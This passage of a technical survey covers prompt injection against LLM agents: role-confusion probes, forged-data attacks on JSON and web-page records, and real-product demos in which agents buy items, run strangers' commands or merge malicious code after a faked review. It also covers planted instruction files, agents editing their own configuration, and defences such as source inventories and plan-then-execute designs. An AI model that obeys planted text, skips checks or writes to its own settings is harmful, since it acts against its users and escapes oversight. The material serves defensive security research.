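Ye and colleagues first tested the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. The probes had not been trained on conversations, so this result was a good sign that they measured something real. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, so its style alone had almost the same effect as the tags.

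In the test closest to an injection, Ye and colleagues took user-written text from 200 real conversations and labelled it as tool output. Userness was still 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b, 85.2% in gpt-oss-120b, 78.7% in Nemotron-3 and about 76% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, though it should have fallen to about zero if the label determined the role. The score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. With correct user tags, Userness in the first three models had been 99.7%, 88.2% and 88.1%, so the wrong label lowered it by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

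These scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a request to send a private file to an outside server. Only the text around the request varied. Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of the request alone, before the model generated anything, and sorted the attempts into bands by score. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between.

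Some of the surrounding texts attributed the request to the user in plain words. They made up 24% of the variants but all of the top 5% by Userness. These attributions shifted the same internal score that a tag shifts, which is the strongest evidence against wording and tags working through two separate channels.

Position also affected the system-role score, which was highest for text near the start of the context and fell steadily with distance. Inserting system tags further on made no difference. A workflow definition at the end of a long system prompt may therefore look less like system text to the model than the developer intended.

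### How far role confusion explains the attacks

Ye and colleagues conclude that, to a model, text that sounds like a role is indistinguishable from text that has that role. Their measurements support a slightly weaker claim, since the tool label had a small effect on Userness. A linear probe also reads only certain directions in the model's activations, so two different internal features can produce the same reading. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, which describes tags and style as the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

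Userness correlated with success across the 1,000 attempts, but a persuasive sentence might raise both. Ye and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by comparing texts that claimed the same role, and Userness still predicted success. They tested the effect of style more directly in a different attack, where they reworded the injected text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

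Ye and colleagues also argue that current models resist injections by remembering known attacks rather than by recognising where text came from. Guo and colleagues' results fit that claim less well, because the GPT-5-Mini model they trained improved against types of attack that were not in its training. But Ye and colleagues ran their role probes on only four open models, not on GPT-5-Mini, and they leave testing defences with the probes to future work. So it is unclear whether training on the hierarchy changes how a model represents a supplier's text, or only how it responds to suspicious requests.

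A role score is also hard to interpret without knowing how harmless text scores in the same setting. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, made this comparison in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026). They adapted five methods that read a model's internal state, including role probes, and ran them on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they compared 2,000 injections with 1,000 harmless texts in the same prompt template, so that a method could not score well just by recognising the template.

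Over all attacks, the role probes reached an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At these values, a harmless text would outscore an attack in roughly a quarter of comparisons, which is far too often to use the score alone as an alarm.

The results looked different once Gupta and Tembey separated the attacks that the model followed from those it did not:

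| Method | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction, while PIShield checks for signs that an injection is present. The role probes behaved more like Attention Tracker, detecting successful attacks better than failed ones, though the difference was small on Gemma. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' account, in which a higher role score is associated with more influence over the response.

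The two studies agree only indirectly, because Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent test measured resemblance to user text. Ye and colleagues also replaced some failed attacks (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with stronger versions that had succeeded, and placed every text behind an explicit boundary between the task and the outside content. An agent's ordinary context may not separate the two as clearly.

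PIShield detected injections best when the model went on to resist them, so noticing an attack is different from being controlled by it. A model can also notice an attack and still comply, a problem that role confusion does not cover. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which included 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it. Better recognition of sources would not necessarily have prevented those failures.

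### A sharp line for parsers and a blurred one for models

A parser separates wording from structure by definition, so the supplier's notes remain a string however persuasive they are. A model has no equivalent rule. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an email and whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same email, with identical wording and format, can be only information or can amount to an instruction to share the details, depending on the rest of the context.

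"Semantic" and "structural" describe how an attacker wrote a text better than they describe what went wrong inside the model. A developer who strips tags from incoming invoices removes one cue the model uses to judge their source, but the model can still be misled by style, position and explicit claims of authorship. The same applies when the forgery imitates trusted data, such as a sender field, instead of a workflow.

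The distinction matters most when a defender chooses a fix. Code can guarantee that an invoice never produces a reserved token, ends the JSON string that holds it or adds to the harness's list of authorised steps, but training can only make the model less likely to mistake the invoice for a workflow.

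## How often models misread forged structure

A JSON library can guarantee that a supplier's note stays inside its field, but a model reading the same record may still misread part of the note as a separate field or a second record. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues published measurements of how often this happens. They call the attack agent data injection, an indirect prompt injection in which the model mistakes outside text for trusted data.

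### Misread as an instruction or as a fact

Choi and colleagues split the data in the context into a trusted part, D_T, such as an email's sender field, and an untrusted part, D_U, such as its body. With I for the instructions and A for the attacker's text, as before, the formula for a successful instruction injection becomes

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (D_T, D_U))

and an agent data injection succeeds when

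LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because both attacks put the outside text in an untrusted field. In the second formula, however, the model responds almost as if the mail service or the harness had written that text.

The second formula also leaves the instructions intact. If an employee asks the agent to process only invoices from approved suppliers, the agent will check the sender, but the sender name it sees may be forged. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results helps little here, because a false sender name isn't an instruction.

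### A check that never ran

An agent's record of its past actions is also trusted data. The model's only evidence that a step is finished is the tool call and its result in the context. If outside text imitates such a record well enough, the model may move on to the next step.

The second step of the invoice workflow looks up the purchase order. Suppose the model itself works through the file, and an invoice contains text that looks like a finished lookup with a matching order. The model may then skip the real lookup and queue the invoice for approval with the false order attached. It has called only tools it is allowed to use and added nothing to the workflow, and the person in accounts sees an invoice that appears to have passed its check.

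A forged record like this one removes a step from the workflow, whereas workflow takeover inserts steps. The removed step may be the one that protects the company. The harness could detect the forgery because it runs the tools itself and its log contains no lookup. If a program, rather than the model, ran the workflow, the variable `order` would be empty at the third step and the program could stop there. The forgery is dangerous when the model alone decides which steps are done and nothing checks its decision against the log.

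### What escaping can and cannot do

Suppose a supplier writes a delivery note that contains quotation marks. The tool escapes them with backslashes before it returns the record:

```json
{"supplier": "Hill Ltd", "notes": "Deliver to the \"north\" gate"}
```

A JSON parser reads this from left to right and tracks whether it is inside a string. It treats a quotation mark after a backslash as an ordinary character, so the note ends only at the last quotation mark.

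The model receives the backslashes too, so it has the information to read the record correctly. But it has only learned what records tend to look like, and nothing forces it to apply the parser's rule at every character. Choi and colleagues found that models often treat an escaped quotation mark as a real boundary. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that programs often store one JSON record as a string inside another, and reading the inner record as structured data is usually helpful.

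Developers still need escaping, because without it the parser, like the model, could misread text in a supplier's note as structure. Escaping protects checks that code runs on the parsed fields, such as comparing the sender with a list of approved suppliers. If the model makes that comparison by reading the record, it may still use a forged sender instead of the real one, even when the escaping is correct.

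### Results for six models

Choi and colleagues first tested models outside an agent. They prepared 157 cases covering seven types of data that tools return. Six types (112 cases) were in JSON: calendar events, cloud files, emails, paper reviews, GitHub issues and GitHub comments. The other 45 cases used the simplified description of a web page that a browsing agent gives its model. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed, but the researchers made up the paper reviews and the web pages.

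Each case asked the model a question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions correctly and 97.8% to 100% of the web-page questions. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's planted data. With no added defence, the success rates were:

| Model | JSON | Web page |
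|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

These percentages appear to come from fewer attacks than the 157 cases suggest. The figures in the JSON column are consistent with 67 attacks per model, which would put the best and worst models only eight attacks apart, too few to rank them. Every figure in the web column is a multiple of one fifteenth, so there may have been only 15 attacks per model. In that case, a measured rate of 33.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The results show that all six models often misread forged structure, but they are too imprecise to help a company choose between them.

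The web-page results also involve a software weakness. The browsing agents the researchers examined do not escape outside text in their page descriptions, so a forged entry can look exactly like a genuine one. In JSON, backslashes at least distinguish the two. This may explain why four of the models did much worse on web pages than on JSON, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had about the same rate on both.

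For JSON, Choi and colleagues also varied how complete the forgery was. When the planted text formed a complete object, such as a comment with an author and a body, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model. When it contained loose fields that did not form a valid structure, they succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. The models were therefore responding to the shape of the whole record as well as to single characters. Wetzler explained structural attacks in terms of next-token prediction, emphasising that models tend to complete unfinished structures. That does not explain why finished objects worked better here. Their resemblance to genuine records seems a better explanation.

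### Forged data against a working agent

Misreading a comment's author matters more if the agent then acts on the mistake. To test whether it does, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 96 office, Slack, banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark Chang and colleagues had used to test imitated chat formats. Choi's team changed the tool results from YAML to JSON, which they consider more common in real agents. With no attack and no added defence, the agent completed 86.5% of the tasks.

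In a comparison of attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time (about two attempts), while 108 new attacks that forged trusted data succeeded 49.1% of the time (53 attempts). With added defences, the success rate of forged data ranged from zero to 50%, and the only defence that reached zero greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete.

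The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but part of it may reflect how familiar each attack was. AgentDojo dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train models against attacks like those in it, whereas the researchers wrote the 108 forgeries for this study and fitted them to the agent's data format. Attackers who revise their attacks would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time, as OpenAI's red-teamers did against a model that had stopped every attack in a fixed test. The gap could narrow if providers train models on forged data.

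The 49.1% figure also doesn't mean that the agent took a harmful action in half the attempts, because Choi's team judged success from the text of arguments and final answers as well as from tool calls and changes to the simulated environment. An agent that included a forged payment when adding up an account's transactions would have given its user a wrong total without moving any money. That may be a minor error for someone who only wants a summary, but it is more serious if the agent uses the total to decide what to pay next.

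### Three demonstrations on real products

Choi and colleagues also attacked products that people use. They report what happened in each case, not how often it happened over repeated attempts.

In the first demonstration, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page, and the agent buys a product. The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. The attacker needed only an ordinary account that could post a review. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements in a way that outsiders cannot easily predict.

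The other two demonstrations involved the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix suggested by a project's maintainer, but the agent runs a stranger's command on the developer's computer. In the other, the developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. Outside text includes a false record of that review, like the forged lookup in the invoice example, so the agent merges malicious code without reading it.

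All three coding agents ask for permission before running a command, but the person approving it may see only what the agent shows them. In the second demonstration, Claude Code described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. In the third, its request named the change to be merged but didn't include the contents or the agent's reasons for thinking it safe. A developer who opened the change separately could have caught the attack, but would then be doing the review that the agent was supposed to do.

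Approval failed differently in the browser. In the paper, Claude in Chrome asks before clicking but does not identify the button. In *Agent Data Injection*, its account of the research, the Vietnamese IT services company FPT IS describes a version that shows the user a plan and then acts without asking again. The agent writes that plan before it reads the page, so the plan cannot mention a purchase that the page later causes. In the same account, the model recognised the trick after placing the order and refused to click "OK" on the receipt, but this did not cancel the order.

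### Vendors' responses and newer models

The researchers reported the problems to all affected vendors before publishing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of the paper. According to FPT IS, the reports went out in January 2026. In July, Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". A vendor may have changed its product without telling the researchers, or after July.

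The shopping attack on Anthropic's browsing agent still worked with newer models that summer. Choi reported in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, that it succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS adds that the retest also succeeded with Claude Sonnet 5, and that nobody had reported criminals using the attack.

FPT IS concludes that the flaw is not in the model, which reads "exactly the structure it was handed". That fairly describes the browsing agents, whose page descriptions leave outside text unescaped, but not the JSON tests, where the tool escaped the text correctly and the models still misread it. A vendor could fix the first problem in the harness alone, but to fix the second, the harness has to do more than produce valid JSON.

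### From forged data to planted workflows

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent presents its data. Choi and colleagues argue that attackers can usually learn it, most reliably when software on the user's own machine builds the format and less so when a vendor's server does. A defender would therefore be unwise to rely on keeping the format secret. Still, the published success rates are for attackers who know the format, and Choi and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker without that knowledge would succeed.

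None of the rates measures workflow takeover. The 157 cases tested whether a model would report a false fact, and the 108 attacks on the agent forged records inside tool results, such as an extra email. Neither test planted a workflow definition. Forged records of past steps are closer to a takeover, but the only evidence about them is the code-review demonstration, which has no success rate. The main tests used JSON and web pages, so they give no figure for an agent that reads its workflow in YAML.

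A takeover could belong to either half of the formal contrast. If the model treats a supplier's planted steps as a new request from the user, that is instruction injection, and GPT-5.2 almost never failed on the benchmark's existing attacks of that kind. If the model instead takes the steps for part of a workflow file that it fetched with a tool, it has made the second kind of mistake, because the file is data despite its delegated authority. The model will still carry out the steps. A test of takeover would have to include a genuine workflow file for the planted steps to imitate, and neither the 0.2% nor the 49.1% comes from such a test.

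## Listing the files and messages an agent obeys

An agent can mistake planted steps for part of its workflow only if it already obeys text of that kind. A defender therefore starts by listing every source the harness uses to build the context, including files that nobody at the company thinks of as instructions.

For each source, the defender records who can write to it, which role it enters with, how long it lasts, and whether software executes it as well as showing it to the model. Suppose that the invoice agent's model works through the workflow file itself, and that the agent also keeps notes on suppliers from one day to the next. Its inventory might look like this:

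| Source | Who can write to it | Role | How long it lasts | Does software execute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developers | System | Until they change it | No |
| Workflow file | Anyone who can edit the folder it is in | Tool, with authority delegated by the employee | Until someone changes it | No, the model follows it |
| Employee's request | The employee | User | One session | No |
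| Invoice | The supplier | Tool | One session | No |
| Purchase order | Purchasing staff, with product descriptions from suppliers | Tool | One session | No |
| Notes on suppliers | The agent, after reading suppliers' text | System | Every later session | No |
| Harness settings | The developers, and the agent if it can edit files | None, since only the harness reads them | Until someone changes them | Yes, they decide which tool calls run |

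The column on write access should list actual permissions, not intended ones. If the workflow file is on a shared drive that the whole accounts department can edit, anyone in the department can change what the agent does. The purchase order comes from the company's own database but still contains outside text. The notes are the riskiest entry because the harness loads them as system text and suppliers can influence what the agent writes in them, even though they cannot open the file.

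### What twelve harnesses load

Real agents have longer inventories. In September 2026, Li and colleagues identified 463 sources in the twelve harnesses they studied. They excluded 161 whose content nobody could freely change, such as instructions built into the product, and could not reproduce the conditions for another 20. They verified the remaining 282 by placing a random marker in each and finding it in the request to the model. The harnesses had 23.5 verified sources on average, ranging from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw.

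Of the 282 sources, 183 (64.9%) entered with the system role, 60 (21.3%) with the user role, 30 (10.6%) with the tool role and 9 (3.2%) with the assistant role. The study had already excluded built-in instructions, so the vendors' own prompts do not explain the large share of system text. Configuration files accounted for 97 sources (34.4%). Another 79 were skills, tool servers and other third-party components, 68 were memory and instruction files, and 38 held information about the environment, such as folder listings. About nine in ten sources outlasted the session, with 181 applying to one project and 74 to all of a user's projects.

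These figures count sources, not how much outside text each one delivers to the model. A single tool source can deliver thousands of web pages, while a settings file in a user's home folder may never contain any outside text. Li and colleagues also counted a file separately for each place a harness could load it from. Even so, a defender who checked only tool results would miss most of the places where instructions can enter.

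The same file can also rank differently across products. Project instruction files such as AGENTS.md enter as user text in Codex and Claude Code, but as system text in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code. In those six products, a file that came with a project outranks what the user types. A company that switches products therefore has to redo the role column, even if its files stay the same.

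Harnesses also differ in where they search for instruction files. Claude Code and Codex search from the current folder up to the top of the project, while Gemini CLI also searches the folders below. Claude Code loads more instruction files from folders whose contents it reads during a task. Some harnesses load only one of several competing files. Codex, for instance, ignores AGENTS.md if the same folder contains an override file, so anyone who can add a file there can replace instructions that the company has reviewed.

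### A published list of sources

Few companies could list all these sources themselves. Li and colleagues spent 40 person-hours listing the sources of just two harnesses by hand, and found 30 in Codex and 42 in Gemini CLI. Their automated tool, which uses a language model to read a harness's source code, found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

They propose that vendors publish a context manifest for each product, listing the sources its harness loads, the role and scope of each, and the rules for loading them. The manifest would resemble a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It would also help attackers choose a target. But attackers can already study the code of open-source harnesses, and they need to find only one useful source, whereas a defender needs to find all of them.

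A vendor's manifest would cover only part of the inventory, because the vendor cannot know who has write access to a customer's folders. The vendor would also have to update it as the product changes. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that lack its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. After an ordinary update, Claude Code may therefore have begun taking instructions from an AGENTS.md that a company had left in a folder for another product.

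### How text gains authority when it moves

Harnesses mark most sources with tags, but tags do not limit a source's authority. Most of the twelve harnesses put the description of each installed skill in the system message, between a pair of tags. The skill's publisher writes that description and can include the same tags that the harness uses. Even a description without tags gains authority from being in the system message, because the harness assigns a role to the whole message.

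Text can also gain authority when the agent copies it. Li and colleagues describe each source as a set of three properties:

S_k = (s_k, ρ_k, σ_k)

Here s_k is the source's content, ρ_k is its role, and σ_k is its scope, which can be a session, a project or everything the user does. Text that the agent copies from source j to source k gains rank if ρ_j < ρ_k, and lasts longer or applies more widely if σ_j < σ_k.

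Suppose an invoice mentions that the supplier now delivers on Tuesdays. While the agent processes the invoice, this sentence is part of a tool result and leaves the context when the session ends. If the agent saves the sentence in its notes, it returns in every later session as system text, with no sign that a supplier wrote it. This is harmless for a delivery day, but an instruction saved the same way would also gain the authority of system text, and it would stay in the notes even if the company deleted the invoice.

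Across the twelve harnesses, Li and colleagues counted 1,761 pairs of sources where copying text from one to the other would raise its role, its scope or both. Their test runs confirmed that many of these routes work. The surest way to close such a route is to deny the agent write access to the files it obeys, but approval prompts and sandboxes don't always do this. When users turned off approval prompts, ten of the twelve agents could edit their own configuration files, while Claude Code and Aider still asked first. Sandboxes are meant to confine an agent to its project folder, but they often left its memory files writable too.

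Li and colleagues reported their findings to all twelve vendors or maintainers. Versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released since then mitigate the problems. The published counts describe earlier versions, so a defender should check which version is in use.

### Text that software executes

A source needs different protection if software acts on it directly. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes settings files for code editors and package managers that run commands when a developer opens a folder or installs a project's dependencies. The Miasma worm used seven of these files, including ones for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, to start the same malicious program. Even a model that resists every injection would not stop these commands, because the editor or package manager runs them without involving the model.

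Some files belong in both categories. A skill for Claude Code, for example, can contain commands that the harness runs when the model selects the skill. The harness inserts their output into the instructions before the model reads them.

A model's own output may also need an entry in the list. Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's response. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, the model recognised an injection in a software issue and quoted it for the user. Cline then treated the tags in the quotation as a tool call and wrote to a file, because it did not check whether the model was requesting an action or reporting one.

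Defenders also need to check what their trusted files refer to. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 websites belonging to large companies and defence contractors. The researchers found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them, which websites publish for AI systems to read. Of these, 120 named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered, so the site owners controlled the files but not what those names led to. The researchers registered a few of the names, and within an hour a machine had run one of their packages.

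### Instruction files in proposed code changes

Many software projects let strangers propose changes. Each proposed set of changes is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. On GitHub, a project can define automatic checks in YAML files, which GitHub calls workflows. Some projects now use an agent in these workflows to review each pull request.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), first published in June and later revised, counted such agents with GitHub's code search. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files referred to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini CLI. These counts show how common the agents are, but not how many run on contributions from strangers or how many an attacker could exploit.

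The weakness arises because the workflow typically downloads a copy of the project with the proposed change already merged in before the agent starts. If the change adds or edits an instruction file, the agent loads that version and treats it as guidance from the project's owners. A contributor can thus instruct the agent that will judge their contribution, even though no maintainer has accepted any of it.

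Isbarov and colleagues tested this on real GitHub workflows in their own temporary projects. In one scenario, a pull request contained a security flaw and a CLAUDE.md file that narrowed the scope of the review. The agent followed the file and did not report the flaw, but it did when the researchers left the file out. In other scenarios, a planted file led the agent to disclose a credential.

To measure the effect of the file itself, they also put the same instructions in the pull request's description, which the agent receives as ordinary user text. Seven of the nine models they tested followed at least one instruction file. In ten of fourteen comparisons, these seven models followed the file but not the description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed both kinds of planted file and refused both descriptions, and ten rewordings of each gave the same results.

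Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of planted file, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. The harness had presented the instructions as the owners' guidance, so the two models that resisted probably judged them by their content. The evidence of resistance is weak, because Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and no successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

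Two of the attacks on Claude Code also worked outside GitHub, succeeding in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, where the researchers built their own workflows. On Hugging Face, the instruction to disclose a credential also worked when placed in the pull request's description. The researchers suspect that this agent did not separate user text from the owners' configuration, but they did not examine it to confirm this.

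### How many automated workflows are exposed

Outsiders can also hijack agents in automated workflows without planting a file. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that outsiders could hijack 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight templates on n8n, a platform for connecting business services. The affected components included two official n8n components and 15 widely used ones on GitHub, among them the official components for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic paid rewards for the findings, and many vendors released fixes.

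This total shows that the exposure is widespread, but not what share of workflows is vulnerable. Dividing it by the number of files that Isbarov and colleagues found would not give that share, because the two studies searched at different times and used different criteria. Some of the 4,174 may now be safe because vendors have fixed components they use.

The attacks in both studies changed what an agent did inside one step of a GitHub workflow but left the workflow file intact, so the word "workflow" can mislead. That YAML file lists the steps of the automation, and GitHub's own software parses and runs it. Protecting the file from edits is necessary, but it would not have stopped these attacks.

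### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package. The agent was following a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

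The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever Security describes one AGENTS.md file on one computer, which isn't enough to conclude that the campaign had been planting such files all that time or on many machines. The company's researchers showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. This file could plausibly have arrived that way, but they did not establish that it did.

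The researchers also tested whether agents would follow such a file. Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). Most of these attempts used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex first changed its own settings, which apply to every project on the computer, so later sessions in other projects would also have run the attacker's command. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which followed it about half the time. Because the attacks differed, the two rates do not show which product is safer.

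As a safeguard, Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders. But Markovic notes that the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there. Trusting a folder is reasonable only while the user controls what goes into it, and a browser can add files to Downloads at any time. Forever Security says that about half its customers run an agent in that folder.

The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed. But the design itself seems flawed, because a harness could refuse to load instructions from the Downloads folder or ask the user again whenever an instruction file appears or changes. Until harnesses do one of these, users can avoid this route by starting agents only in project folders.

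### Prose instructions and workflow markup

None of these incidents or large studies shows an agent adopting a planted YAML or XML workflow in place of its own. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder and the instruction files in *GitInject* contained prose. They worked because they were in locations whose contents the harness treats as instructions. In the attacks that Fendley and colleagues studied, the text came through ordinary channels such as comments on a software project.

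Markup mattered more in some of Li and colleagues' demonstrations. The demonstration against Cline comes closest to workflow takeover because the harness acted on tags an outsider had written, but those tags represented single tool calls. In two others, outside text imitated a trusted source's markup, but the researchers did not measure how much the imitation contributed.

An inventory helps against instructions injected as either prose or markup. An attacker who can write to a trusted file doesn't have to imitate a role or tags, because the harness supplies them. If only authorised people can write to such files, an attacker has to rely on the model mistaking a source it should not obey for one it should. That attack is harder, and other defences can address it.

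### Deciding what may count as a definition

Isbarov and colleagues compared several defences for agents that review pull requests. They tried each one on nine attacks, six of which used a planted instruction file, and on five ordinary reviews:

| Defence | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not store the project's access token in the downloaded copy | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
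| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the downloaded copy | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted contributors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Combine the token, tool and Markdown measures | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Add the limit on contributors to that combination | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, regardless of the model, because the agent never saw the planted text. The limit on contributors stopped every attack in this set, but only by excluding strangers' work from review, and it would not help against a bad instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. Having a person decide whether to merge prevented automatic merging but did not make the reviews more accurate. Nine attacks and five reviews are too few to say how well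 each measure would work elsewhere.

A filter for Markdown also misses configuration files in other formats. Gemini CLI, for example, can load custom commands from TOML files, and Isbarov and colleagues expect vendors to keep adding new file types. They recommend keeping every agent-configuration file from an untrusted branch away from the agent. A branch is a separate line of changes to a project, which maintainers normally review before merging it into the main one.

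Specifying where definitions may come from is safer than listing everything that must be removed. The workflow can start the agent in a copy of the main branch and supply the proposed change as text to review. The agent then loads only the versions of the project's instructions that the maintainers have accepted, including those in any new file types the vendor has added. This arrangement was not part of the comparison. The text of the change could still contain an injection, but the agent would no longer receive it as the owners' guidance.

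The invoice agent needs the same rule for its workflow file. The harness should load the approved version from a fixed location, so that which file counts as "our invoice workflow" doesn't depend on the employee's wording or a folder search. Only the people responsible for the process should be able to change the file. The agent should not have write access to it, to its own settings or to any other instruction file. If the agent has to keep notes on suppliers, the harness can load them with the tool role, so that they count as information rather than instructions.

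Someone other than the author should then review each change. GitHub also lets maintainers require approval before a workflow runs on an outsider's pull request, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that this only controls whether the agent starts. Once a maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same files it would have read without the approval step, so the reviewer has to check the instruction files as well as the code.

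Automated scanning offers limited help with that review. Google Cloud reports that scanners that look for known patterns often miss malicious settings and instruction files because the files' syntax is valid. Google Cloud uses a language model to analyse what such files would do, which may catch more.

People can miss things too, especially in long files. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder contained 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking guidelines, and a reviewer could easily overlook an extra instruction to install a package. A short structured workflow is easier to check. If someone adds a step to the invoice workflow, the reviewer will see a new entry naming the tool it calls.

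## Keeping outside text away from the choice of actions

An approved workflow file defines which steps a company has authorised, but a model that reads an invoice while choosing its next tool call may still follow a step the supplier wrote in it. Context isolation prevents this by keeping outside text away from the component that chooses actions.

The term "context isolation" has two meanings. Zenity Labs, which recommends it to companies that build agent frameworks, means having one component reason in natural language and another produce the structured tool call. This could help against schema exploitation, because the model that fills in the call would no longer receive an invoice's half-completed record. It does little against workflow takeover if the reasoning component is given the invoice, because that component's prose output can still name emailing the purchase order as the next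 step.

Other researchers separate untrusted text from the planner, the component that decides which tools to call and in what order. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Developers can apply it with a fixed plan, two separate models, or labels that record where each value came from.

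### A plan made before the agent opens the invoice

In the plan-then-execute design, the planner receives the employee's request, the approved workflow and the list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a fixed list of calls: read the invoice, find the purchase order, queue both for approval. The harness stores this list before running any of it. If the invoice's notes contain a step that emails the purchase order to an outsider, the harness does not make that call because it is not on the list, even if a model that reads the notes treats that step as legitimate.

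The invoice agent may not need a model to plan, because the company has already written the three steps and a program can run them. Models are more useful as planners when requests vary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Because the planner has already written the address, text in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

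The protection therefore depends on how much the plan fixes. A plan that lists only the tools leaves every argument open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a file assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. Fixing every argument in advance would prevent this, but the invoice agent cannot fill in the order number until something has read the invoice.

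A harness can also take tools away when the agent starts reading outside text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such a "fence" prevents an injection from leaking anything that the plan would not have disclosed anyway. The proof assumes that, no later than the first read of outside text, the harness permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing.

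Revoking the email tool only after the agent has opened the invoice would give a planted step time to use it. A fence also prevents the agent from emailing the supplier a reply later in the same run. Dongol's result covers only leaks, not false data or harmful actions that disclose nothing.

### One model to read and another to act

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model chooses tool calls but never sees untrusted text, which a quarantined model without tools reads instead.

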